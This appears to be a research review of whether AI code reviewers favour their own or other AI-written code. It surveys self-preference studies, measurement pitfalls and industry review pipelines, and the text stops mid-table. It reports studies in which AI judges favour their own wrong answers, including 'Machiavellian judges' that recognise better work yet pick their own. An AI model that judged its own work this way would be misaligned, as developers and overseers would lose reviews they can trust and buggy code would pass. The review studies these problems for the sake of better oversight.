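# Do AI reviewers judge AI-written code differently from human-written code, and what it means for oversight

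## How AI systems review code, and what would count as bias

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. On GitHub, the best-known site for shared code, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the common code base. Reviewers look for bugs, security holes and bad design, and they also learn how the code is changing. Language models now write much of the world's new code, and increasingly they review it too. An AI judge is a language model that grades an output or chooses between outputs. An AI reviewer is an AI judge that comments on a code change or decides whether to accept it.

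Review by a second person works partly because that person did not write the code and does not share all of the author's assumptions. If one model both writes and reviews the code, it is unclear how much of that separation remains. An AI reviewer's verdict might depend on whether the code came from itself, another model or a person, as well as on whether the code is correct. Some researchers hold that AI judges favour AI-written work, especially their own. Others attribute most of the apparent favouritism to real differences in quality or to faulty measurement. A third view is that shared mistakes are a greater concern than favouritism, because even an impartial reviewer will miss the author's bugs if it makes the same mistakes.

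### One pull request under review

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make an online shop retry a card payment when the bank's server doesn't respond. The agent edits three files and opens a pull request. The code has a bug. If the bank took the money but its reply got lost, the retry charges the customer twice.

At a minimum, an AI reviewer receives the diff (the lines added and removed) and a description of the task. Commercial services supply more. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for its review service, describes several agents that read the diff in parallel, with access to the rest of the code base. Each looks for a different class of fault, and the team can add its own instructions in a file. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves, to filter out false alarms. The service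 removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches each as a comment on the relevant line. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

Some reviewers can also run command-line tools. GitHub announced in *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) that Copilot, its AI assistant, now uses a wider set of them to check the code it reviews. In the shop example, a reviewer with only the diff has to work out the double charge by reading, while one with tools can simulate a lost reply and count the charges. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests for this reason: the programmer states a rule that must always hold, such as "no order is charged twice", and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. Those inputs do not share the bias of the agent that wrote the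 code, but the rule might if the same agent wrote it. For example, an agent that overlooked the lost reply when writing the code may also fail to test for it.

The role of AI reviewers in approving code has changed within a year. Anthropic's service comments on pull requests but doesn't approve or block them. When Anthropic released it to customers in March, the company was already using it on nearly every pull request of its own (Anthropic, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026). In late August, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). Days later, GitHub introduced a feature that lets Copilot approve pull requests, which is in public preview and off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Once an administrator turns it on,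 Copilot's approval counts towards the number the repository requires, so an AI can formally clear code for merging (Cornelißen, *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, 2026).

Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, a set of agents for reviews, fixes and policy-based approvals (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). A developer can try it with a single command. Claude then opens the pull request under the developer's name, reviews the change, fixes the reported issues it judges valid, and watches the pull request for up to seven days (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). A bias towards the author could therefore enter at two points. Claude might overlook the double charge during the review, or it might find the double charge and then dismiss the complaint as invalid.

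### How common this is

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) names CodeRabbit as the sponsor. CodeRabbit sells an AI review tool, so it stands to gain if customers worry about agents that check their own work. The 47% figure also does not show whether the reviewing agent ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, or in the same session.

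In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said that they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. When an AI review tool flags a problem, 74% always or usually have a person verify it. This can catch false alarms but not bugs that the tool failed to flag, and favouritism would do harm by leaving bugs unflagged.

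The most detailed account of a team that works this way is Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which follows a typical change through the checks. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate pass checks security. Unresolved findings from either the bug review or the security review block the merge. A classifier then rates the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always require a person. Afterwards, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the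 team can quickly switch off or undo what breaks. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, who may be the author.

Long review loops are one hazard. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a single pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

The results look good on the team's own measure. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is evidence that the whole system works, including its layers and rollback, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer is impartial. Reverts count only the faults somebody noticed, and the team can deal with some faults by switching off a feature instead of reverting its code. Because one author wrote 90% of the code, there is also little human-written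 code for comparison.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post on a programmer's personal blog, objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude, so five votes may share one blind spot. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies made 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of them they found a serious bug. Several of these reviews covered the same change, and the serious bugs lie in only about ten changes. The numbers are rough, as the post admits: 12 of the 29 come from one large pull request, and some of the bugs arrived after Claude's review. Nor does paddo report a second Claude pass over the same changes, so there is no telling how many of the bugs Claude would have caught on another try.

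### Scoring one item, or choosing between two

Experiments on AI judges mostly use one of two formats. In the scoring format, the judge sees one piece of work and gives it a mark, or accepts or rejects it. This is closer to real review, where a pull request seldom has a competing version. In the choosing format, the judge sees two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one, which reveals small differences that a ten-point scale would hide. But the judge has to pick one even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. A judge might therefore choose its own work in 60% of pairs and still accept its own and others' pull requests at the same rate.

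Choosing between two solutions has a further complication, because language models often favour whichever item comes first, or whichever comes last. Suppose a judge picks the first solution 70% of the time regardless of its content, and an experimenter always puts the judge's own solution first. The judge will appear to prefer its own work 70% of the time, even though it has no such preference. Experimenters can correct for this by presenting every pair twice, with the order swapped. The judge's own work then wins 70% of the time in first place and 30% in second, which averages out at 50%. Some experimenters go further and count only the pairs on which the judge picks the same solution both times. This is cleaner, but it discards the close calls, where mild favouritism would mainly show up.

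### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

"AI reviewers favour AI code" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may be silent on the rest.

The most common comparison sets a model's own work against another model's. A judge that favours its own output shows self-preference, but this is not necessarily bias, because the judge may have written the better code. Experimenters can therefore test both solutions and keep only the cases in which the judge's own solution is wrong and the other is right. Favouring its own solution in those cases is harmful self-preference. Even then, the judge may not be partial towards the author, because a model that overlooked the lost bank reply while writing the code may overlook it again while reviewing and approve the code for that reason.

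Comparing AI-written with human-written code comes closer to what worries people who run software teams, but the two groups of authors differ in many ways besides being human or not. They may get different tasks, write changes of different length and comment more or less heavily, and the human author may know things about the project that appear nowhere in the diff. Any of these differences could lead to a higher acceptance rate for AI-written pull requests. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people and models solve the same tasks and running the same tests on both. Even then, the result applies to AI authors as a class. A judge could prefer the style that most models share without particularly preferring its own.

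An experimenter can also keep the code the same and change only the author label, a true or false statement of who wrote it. The judge reads the same function twice, labelled once as a person's work and once as an AI's. With enough trials to average out the randomness in the model's answers, any difference in the verdicts must come from the label, because the code is identical. This comparison isolates its cause better than any other, but it measures only the response to a claim about authorship. A judge's verdicts could be unaffected by labels and still favour code that reads like its own, or they could depend on labels without favouring such code. Labels in real repositories are also unreliable. For example, when Claude opens a pull request through the command Osmani describes, the pull request carries the developer's name.

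The last comparison keeps the code and the model fixed but varies whether the model judges the code in the session that produced it or in a fresh one. Self-attribution bias is a more favourable rating for work that the conversation presents as the judge's own earlier action. The original session also contains useful information, such as the developer's clarifications, failed attempts and test results, so a more favourable rating there may just be better informed. A fair experiment therefore has to give the fresh reviewer the same information.

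Anthropic's local review command used to run inside the author's conversation and now runs by default in its own context window. Anthropic says it made the change to keep the review from filling up the conversation, but the change also removes one possible source of bias. The reviewer may still be the same model that wrote the code.

### Measuring errors

A reviewer that accepts or rejects code changes can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct changes it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct changes accepted and the share of wrong changes rejected. In the invented example below, a reviewer reviews 100 changes written by its own model and 100 written by another.

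| Author of the code | Correct: accepted / rejected | Wrong: accepted / rejected | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own model | 72 / 8 | 8 / 12 | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Another model | 54 / 6 | 8 / 32 | 10% | 20% | 85% |

The reviewer accepts 80 of its own model's changes and 62 of the other's, a gap of 18 points. Most of the gap is justified, because 80 of its own model's changes are correct and only 60 of the other's are. The reviewer accepts 20% of the other model's wrong changes. If it accepted its own model's wrong changes at the same rate, it would accept 76 of that model's changes in total. So 14 points of the gap come from the difference in quality, and 4 come from leniency towards its own model's wrong code.

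The leniency would not show up in simpler measures. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84% on changes written by the reviewer's own model and 86% on changes written by the other model. Eight wrong changes get through in each group, and they make up a smaller share of accepted changes for the reviewer's own model (8 of 80, or 10%) than for the other (8 of 62, or 13%). A team that tracked only how many merged changes it had to revert would conclude that self-review was working fine.

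When a reviewer gives scores instead of verdicts, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct change scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct changes score 8, 6 and 5, and two wrong ones score 7 and 4. The correct change scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. If the reviewer adds two points to all five because it favors their author, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But a team that merges everything scoring 6 or more will now merge both wrong changes instead of one. An AUROC calculated separately for each author's code therefore cannot detect a uniform bonus for one author.

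Bias is any difference in verdicts between authors that remains when the quality of their code is equal. Equal quality is hard to establish. Tests miss some bugs, and they don't measure how readable the code is, which is a good reason to prefer one solution to another. Wrong changes also differ in how hard they are to spot. A strong model may make fewer but subtler mistakes than a weak one, in which case the 40% in the table could arise without any favouritism. One way to find out is to give the same wrong changes to an unrelated reviewer of similar skill. If that reviewer also accepts 40% of them, the bugs are probably just hard to see. If it accepts only 20%, the first reviewer either favours its own model's code or misses its own model's mistakes.

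## The view that AI judges favour AI-written work

The argument for this view is that training gives a language model strong preferences about what a good answer looks like, and the model applies them both when it writes and when it judges. It should therefore rate work in its own style above equally good work in another style. Because most models learn from similar text and feedback, they may also favour each other's work over equally good work by people. This bias would not depend on the judge being told who wrote the work.

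Nearly all the evidence comes from prose: news summaries, chat answers, product descriptions and CVs. No model reviewed a code change in any of the experiments below. Some of the chat collections probably include programming questions, but none of the papers reports a separate result for code.

### Recognising one's own writing

Researchers had noticed that GPT-4 gave its own answers high marks. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) then examined whether models do this because they recognise their own work. Work counts as a model's "own" here if the same underlying model wrote and judged it, whether or not the model knows this.

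The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article came with a summary written by a person, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each wrote another. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, both unlabelled, and answered either which it preferred, to measure self-preference, or which it had written, to measure self-recognition. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 means no preference. In a second version, the model saw one summary at a time and either rated it from one to five or said whether it had written it.

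GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Its self-preference score was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored about 0.5 on both. All three models favoured their own summaries most when the alternative was written by a person. When shown one summary at a time, every model was worse at recognising its own, and Llama 2 rated summaries from all sources about the same.

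The experiment had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but the two models' choices can be checked against each other. If GPT-4 picked its own summary over GPT-3.5's for 80% of articles, and GPT-3.5 picked its own for 40%, the shares would add up to 120%. Both models would then have picked their own summary for at least 20% of the articles, and at most one of them could be right each time. The real scores also added up to more than 100%.

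To find out whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of examples that taught them to identify their own summaries and didn't mention quality. Training on 500 XSUM articles raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on that collection from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. Both scores also rose on CNN/DailyMail, which the model had not trained on. Across many such runs, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear. Judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries, so better writing doesn't explain the result. Author labels also affected preference, at least on XSUM, where GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with the labels swapped.

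This is the best-known evidence that models favour their own work because they recognise it, but it is weaker than the straight-line relationship between recognition and preference scores suggests. Llama 2's results were erratic. After training on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, it had a recognition score of 0.59 on that collection and a preference score of exactly 0.50. The control runs also weaken the evidence. Panickssery and colleagues trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail dropped to 0.18 after vowel training, and its preference score dropped to 0.17. One possible reason is that every task used nearly the same prompt and asked for a "1" or a "2". A model that has learned a rule for choosing between two summaries in one task may apply it in the others, which would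 make the two scores move together without one causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial.

### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't involve recognition at all. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how much a finished text would surprise the model. For a text of N tokens,

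perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A text's perplexity is 4 if the model assigns every token a probability of one in four, and 20 if it assigns every token a probability of one in twenty. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it assigned high probabilities.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Eight of the models then acted as judges. The measure comes from research on fair classifiers, where "equal opportunity" means that deserving candidates from two groups have the same chance of selection. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

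bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people preferred that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4, as judge, agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the other answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 (42.5%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Two early open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also clearly favoured their own answers, while three judges slightly favoured other models' answers over their own. However, GPT-4 had won 88% of its comparisons, so its 278 losses may include many close calls, which may explain some of the difference.

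Wataoka and colleagues then used perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, to measure how much more predictable one answer in each pair was than the other, and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four of the six models in this test did so more strongly than people did. The comparison with people matters because more predictable answers may also be better. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

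If this is right, self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text. A judge could favour its own answers without knowing who wrote them, so hiding the author's name would not help. It should also favour answers from other models, to the extent that they learned from similar data, and from people who write conventionally. The main gap in the evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. They found the same preference for predictable answers in the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but the data included no answers written by those models, so that test couldn't separate familiarity from authorship.

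### AI text against human text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour AI text in general. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote competing descriptions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the original advertisement to a list of features, so that the writing model had the facts without the human prose. Each model then compared a human text with an AI text and chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend. Every pair appeared in both orders.

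Laurito and colleagues define bias as how much more often models choose AI text than people do, since people may like AI prose too. They therefore asked research assistants to choose as well, without telling them who had written each text.

| Author of the AI text | Item described | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
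| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products (53 points), moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. The human results in the table come from only 13 people, six for each kind of item. Even if those people were unusual, that is unlikely to explain the gap for products. The film result also doesn't separate style from content, because the models wrote their plot summaries from a title and a year and may have included different events.

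*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) also tested whether models favoured their own text, since the same five models wrote and judged. It compared cases in which a model judged its own text with those in which it judged another model's, adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how much each judge favoured AI text. For product descriptions, judges chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and another model's text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, but it could have missed a smaller one. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

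This fits Wataoka's mechanism better than it fits self-recognition. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but anyone can recalculate the numbers from public data. The same test on an older experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a much larger own-model advantage, about 15 points. In that experiment the models read passages that answered factual questions, so a model's own passage also repeated the answer that model would give. Code has the same complication, because a model's own code repeats its interpretation of the task.

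Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour CVs they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions. Each model then compared its version with the human one. After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference bias of 67% to 82% across the major models. These are bias scores based on fairness measures, so 67% does not mean that a model chose its own version in 67% of pairs.

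They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. An applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified applicant with a human-written CV. For example, if the second applicant had a 20% chance, the first would have a 25% to 32% chance. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. This result best illustrates why the view's supporters worry, because a model's preference for one text over another can lose an applicant an interview. But a model does the screening in the simulation, and an employer who reads the CVs might correct some of its decisions.

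Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to models recognising their own writing. They reduced it by telling the judge to ignore where a CV came from, or by having it vote alongside smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. These measures removed 17% to 63% of the bias against human-written CVs, depending on the model. Their comparisons between models also point to a preference for AI writing that models share. GPT-4o had a bias of over 80% against human CVs but no consistent preference for its own versions over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own versions, by 69% against Llama 3.3 and 28% against GPT-4o. A shared preference can explain GPT-4o's choices, but DeepSeek-V3's seem to need an explanation more specific to that model.

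### Favouring relatives

A team that doesn't want a model to review its own code might switch to another model from the same company. Whether that helps depends on family bias, the tendency of models to favour work by other models in their family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured both family bias and self-preference. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained people and all nine models rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness.

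To keep bias apart from ability, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + d (if a relative of the judge wrote it)

Here *a* measures how generous the judge is overall, and *b* how closely it follows the human ratings. After accounting for both, *c* measures self-preference and *d* measures family bias. In the paper's example, *a* is zero, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to the one by an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

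The measured effects were far smaller than in that illustration. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1. That is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so it could decide which of them ranks first.

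Neither controlling for length nor replacing the human ratings with scores from unrelated models changed these estimates much. But the regression assumes that judges and people have the same preferences apart from self-preference. If a judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and also writes in that style, the regression will count the difference as self-preference. It can show that a judge overrates its own work, but it can't separate Wataoka's explanation from Panickssery's.

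Later work has found elsewhere that AI judges favour models from their own family. Żatuchin cites Awuni and colleagues, who found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for such models, even though no judge scored its own output. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of the AI–AI bias data, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not particularly favour each other's text. That result is weak evidence because the data included only one pair of related models.

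### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested more recent models and compared only answers that were about equally good, rather than correcting for quality afterwards. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, three of which involved writing code. Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, deliberately chosen as difficult cases, into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method 79.8% of the time.

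Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, once in each order. A pair counted as self-preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. To see how often this would happen without self-preference, Yang and colleagues gave the same judge pairs of answers by two other models, named one as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose the target both times.

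| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Chose the target both times | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (DeepSeek) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. So bias is common, but often in the opposite direction to the one this view predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own. The two studies used different methods, but a team should probably not assume that a result for one version of a model will hold for the next.

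Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could tell good answers from bad ones, using pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than eight points, and Yang and colleagues call them "Machiavellian judges" because they can recognise quality and still favour their own work. Four were biased against their own answers by more than eight points, and the other three were roughly neutral. Yang and colleagues say that stronger models often show more bias. Their figures support this if bias in either direction counts, since 10 of the 13 capable judges had a bias of more than eight points, compared with 4 of the 7 weaker ones. But there was no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and how far it favoured them, so it is safer to conclude only that a strong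 model can't be presumed neutral.

The method also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. They argue that subtracting the second share cancels any general taste in style, but the target is an arbitrary choice between two answers. If a judge likes long answers, the target will be the longer one about half the time, so this taste hardly affects the second share. It does affect the first share if the judge itself writes long answers, so a positive score could come from a taste in style that the judge would apply to anyone's work. One Qwen model's figures in the breakdown by type of task are also hard to reconcile with its overall score. Its bias is 12.4 points overall but at least 33.6 in each of the three categories that make up 86% of the requests.

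The proposed remedy is to have the judge compare the answers on each of five qualities, including relevance and accuracy, instead of picking the better answer overall. The answer that wins on at least three qualities wins the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style sways an overall impression more easily than a judgement about accuracy alone. When Yang and colleagues tried this on four judges with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges still spotted clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a single verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

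Much of the average improvement comes from one model, LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three improved by only 10% to 20% on average, depending on how the paper calculated the overall average. Anthropic's review service does something similar by giving each agent a different class of fault to look for, but nobody has shown that this makes its reviews more impartial.

### From prose to code

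Supporters of this view can point out that a pull request contains a good deal of prose, including a description of the change, the reasons for it and comments in the code. When one AI writes the description and another reads it, the situation is close to the product experiment, where only the item's presentation changed. Models also have habits in the code itself, such as how they name variables and handle errors. If judges favour predictable text, they may also favour conventional code, and AI-written code may be more conventional than a person's. Wataoka's mechanism doesn't depend on whether models can recognise their own code.

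There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in code review. First, a reviewer can demonstrate that code is wrong, for instance by running it, while there is no test for whether a product description is good. Second, Wataoka and colleagues found that many individual cases of GPT-4 favouring itself involved differences in style rather than clear factual errors. In one, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while people preferred the answer that simply gave the list. A reviewer that has spotted a bug that charges an online shop's customers twice has less scope to judge the code on style.

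The other reason is that the largest effects come from experiments that made a judge choose between two texts, often when little else separated them, whereas a code reviewer seldom has two versions to compare. The experiment discussed here that used separate scores, by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, found a bias of about 0.02. A shift that small would alter the verdict only on borderline changes.

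## The view that the favouritism is mostly quality or measurement error

Studies of self-preference typically compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives to others' answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues object that this comparison makes a fair judge look biased if its own answers are better.

A second objection is that if a judge can't solve a hard task, it will often fail to recognise the right answer. It may then pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it is guessing or because the mistake looks plausible. It might have done the same if another model had written the wrong answer, so the choice isn't necessarily favouritism. Judges of code do make errors that have nothing to do with authorship. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), for example, the measured accuracy of general-purpose models differed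 by 8 to 24 points depending on whether the measure accounted for the order of the two solutions.

### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the first objection on tasks where a computer can check the answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, and MBPP+, a collection of short Python tasks with thorough tests. The judges were 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw every pair in both orders and could pick either answer or call a tie. A pick in one order and a tie in the other counted as a pick, while two conflicting picks counted as a tie.

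The simplest of their measures covers every comparison:

self-preference ratio = comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer ÷ all comparisons

The other two use only the tasks on which exactly one of the two answers is right:

legitimate share = times the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right ÷ times the judge picks its own answer

harmful self-preference = times the judge picks its own answer although only the rival's is right ÷ times only the rival's answer is right

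Chen and colleagues calculate each measure against one rival at a time and then average over the seven.

Suppose a judge and a rival both attempt 100 programming tasks. Only the judge's answer is right on 30 of them, and only the rival's is right on 10. The judge picks its own answer on 28 of the 30 and 7 of the 10, or 35 times in total. It was right in 28 of those 35 cases, so 80% of its self-preference is legitimate. Its harmful self-preference is 70%, because it picked its own answer on 7 of the 10 tasks where only the rival was right. If it calls a tie on the other 60 tasks, its self-preference ratio is 35%, since it picked its own answer on 35 of the 100 tasks.

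On MBPP+, models that wrote better code were also better judges of it (a correlation of 0.90). They picked their own code more often too (a correlation of 0.77), and they were usually right to. For two of the largest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, the preference for their own code was justified 85% and 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own work mostly for good reason.

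When the strong models were wrong, however, they often still preferred their own answers. Chen and colleagues put this harmful self-preference at roughly 50% to 75% for large models on code, though the averages in their detailed results are somewhat lower, from 40% for Gemma-2-27B to 68% for Llama-3.1-70B, with Qwen2.5-72B at 63%. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a right one 86% of the time. Harmful self-preference rose clearly with model ability on maths and factual questions, but only weakly on code, where the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 65%.

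The legitimate share is a weaker defence than it looks, because it depends heavily on how often the judge writes the better answer. In the example above, a judge that always picked its own answer would be right on 30 of the 40 tasks, a legitimate share of 75%. A judge that tossed a coin would also score 75% on average, so the 80% in the example is only slightly better than a judge would get without reading the answers. Most of the seven rivals were weak. When the rival was GPT-4o, the legitimate share on code fell to 40% for Qwen2.5-72B and 31% for Llama-3.3-70B. A strong model may well deserve to win against weak ones, but a team that asks one leading model to compare its code with another's can't assume that the judge's preference for its own code is deserved.

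The harmful self-preference measure has the opposite fault, because it counts every wrong pick as favouritism. The coin-tossing judge would score 50% on it. The measure also covers only tasks that the judge failed when writing the code itself, and those are the tasks it is most likely to misjudge.

The 11 judges are also old models, all from 2024, and in the main experiment they had to give a one-letter verdict without any reasoning. The models that review code in late 2026 are much stronger and usually reason before giving a verdict. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current reviewer would favour its own buggy code, but the experiment is still useful for telling the explanations apart.

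### Setting wrong answers against wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the missing control. When a judge has answered a task wrongly, they find another model that also answered it wrongly. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one, and then compares the other model's wrong answer with the same right one. They call this control the evaluator quality baseline, and it gives

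excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge votes for its own faulty functions 45% of the time and for other models' faulty functions 38% of the time. It judges these tasks badly whoever wrote the code, and at most 7 of those 45 percentage points come from its having written the function. If several other models failed the same task, Roytburg and colleagues average over them.

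They applied the control to the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues' tasks and Panickssery's news summaries, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. Each test covered one judge on one collection of tasks. With the control applied, the judge still favoured its own wrong answers by a statistically significant amount in 28 of the 54 tests in the published results, a share reported as 51%. On average, subtracting the control removed 89.6% of the measured harmful self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The abstract puts the 51% and 89.6% figures in one sentence, which can be read as saying that the statistically significant tests contain 89.6% of the self-preference. The body of the paper makes clear that 89.6% is the part explained by poor judging.

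The 89.6% also matches a plain average of the reductions in the 50 tests that didn't involve news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100%, because the judge favoured its own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. Counting such judges as neutral would lower the average to about 85%. The baseline is a bigger problem, because the original measure treats every wrong pick as self-preference. The control would therefore remove 100% of the score of a judge that picked at random. Most of the 89.6% is ordinary error that should not have counted as bias, so the figure is little help in judging whether the remaining bias is small enough to ignore.

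The results for code make this clearer. The table gives the probability that each judge voted for a wrong function over a right one.

| Judge | Its own wrong code | Other models' wrong code | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 points |
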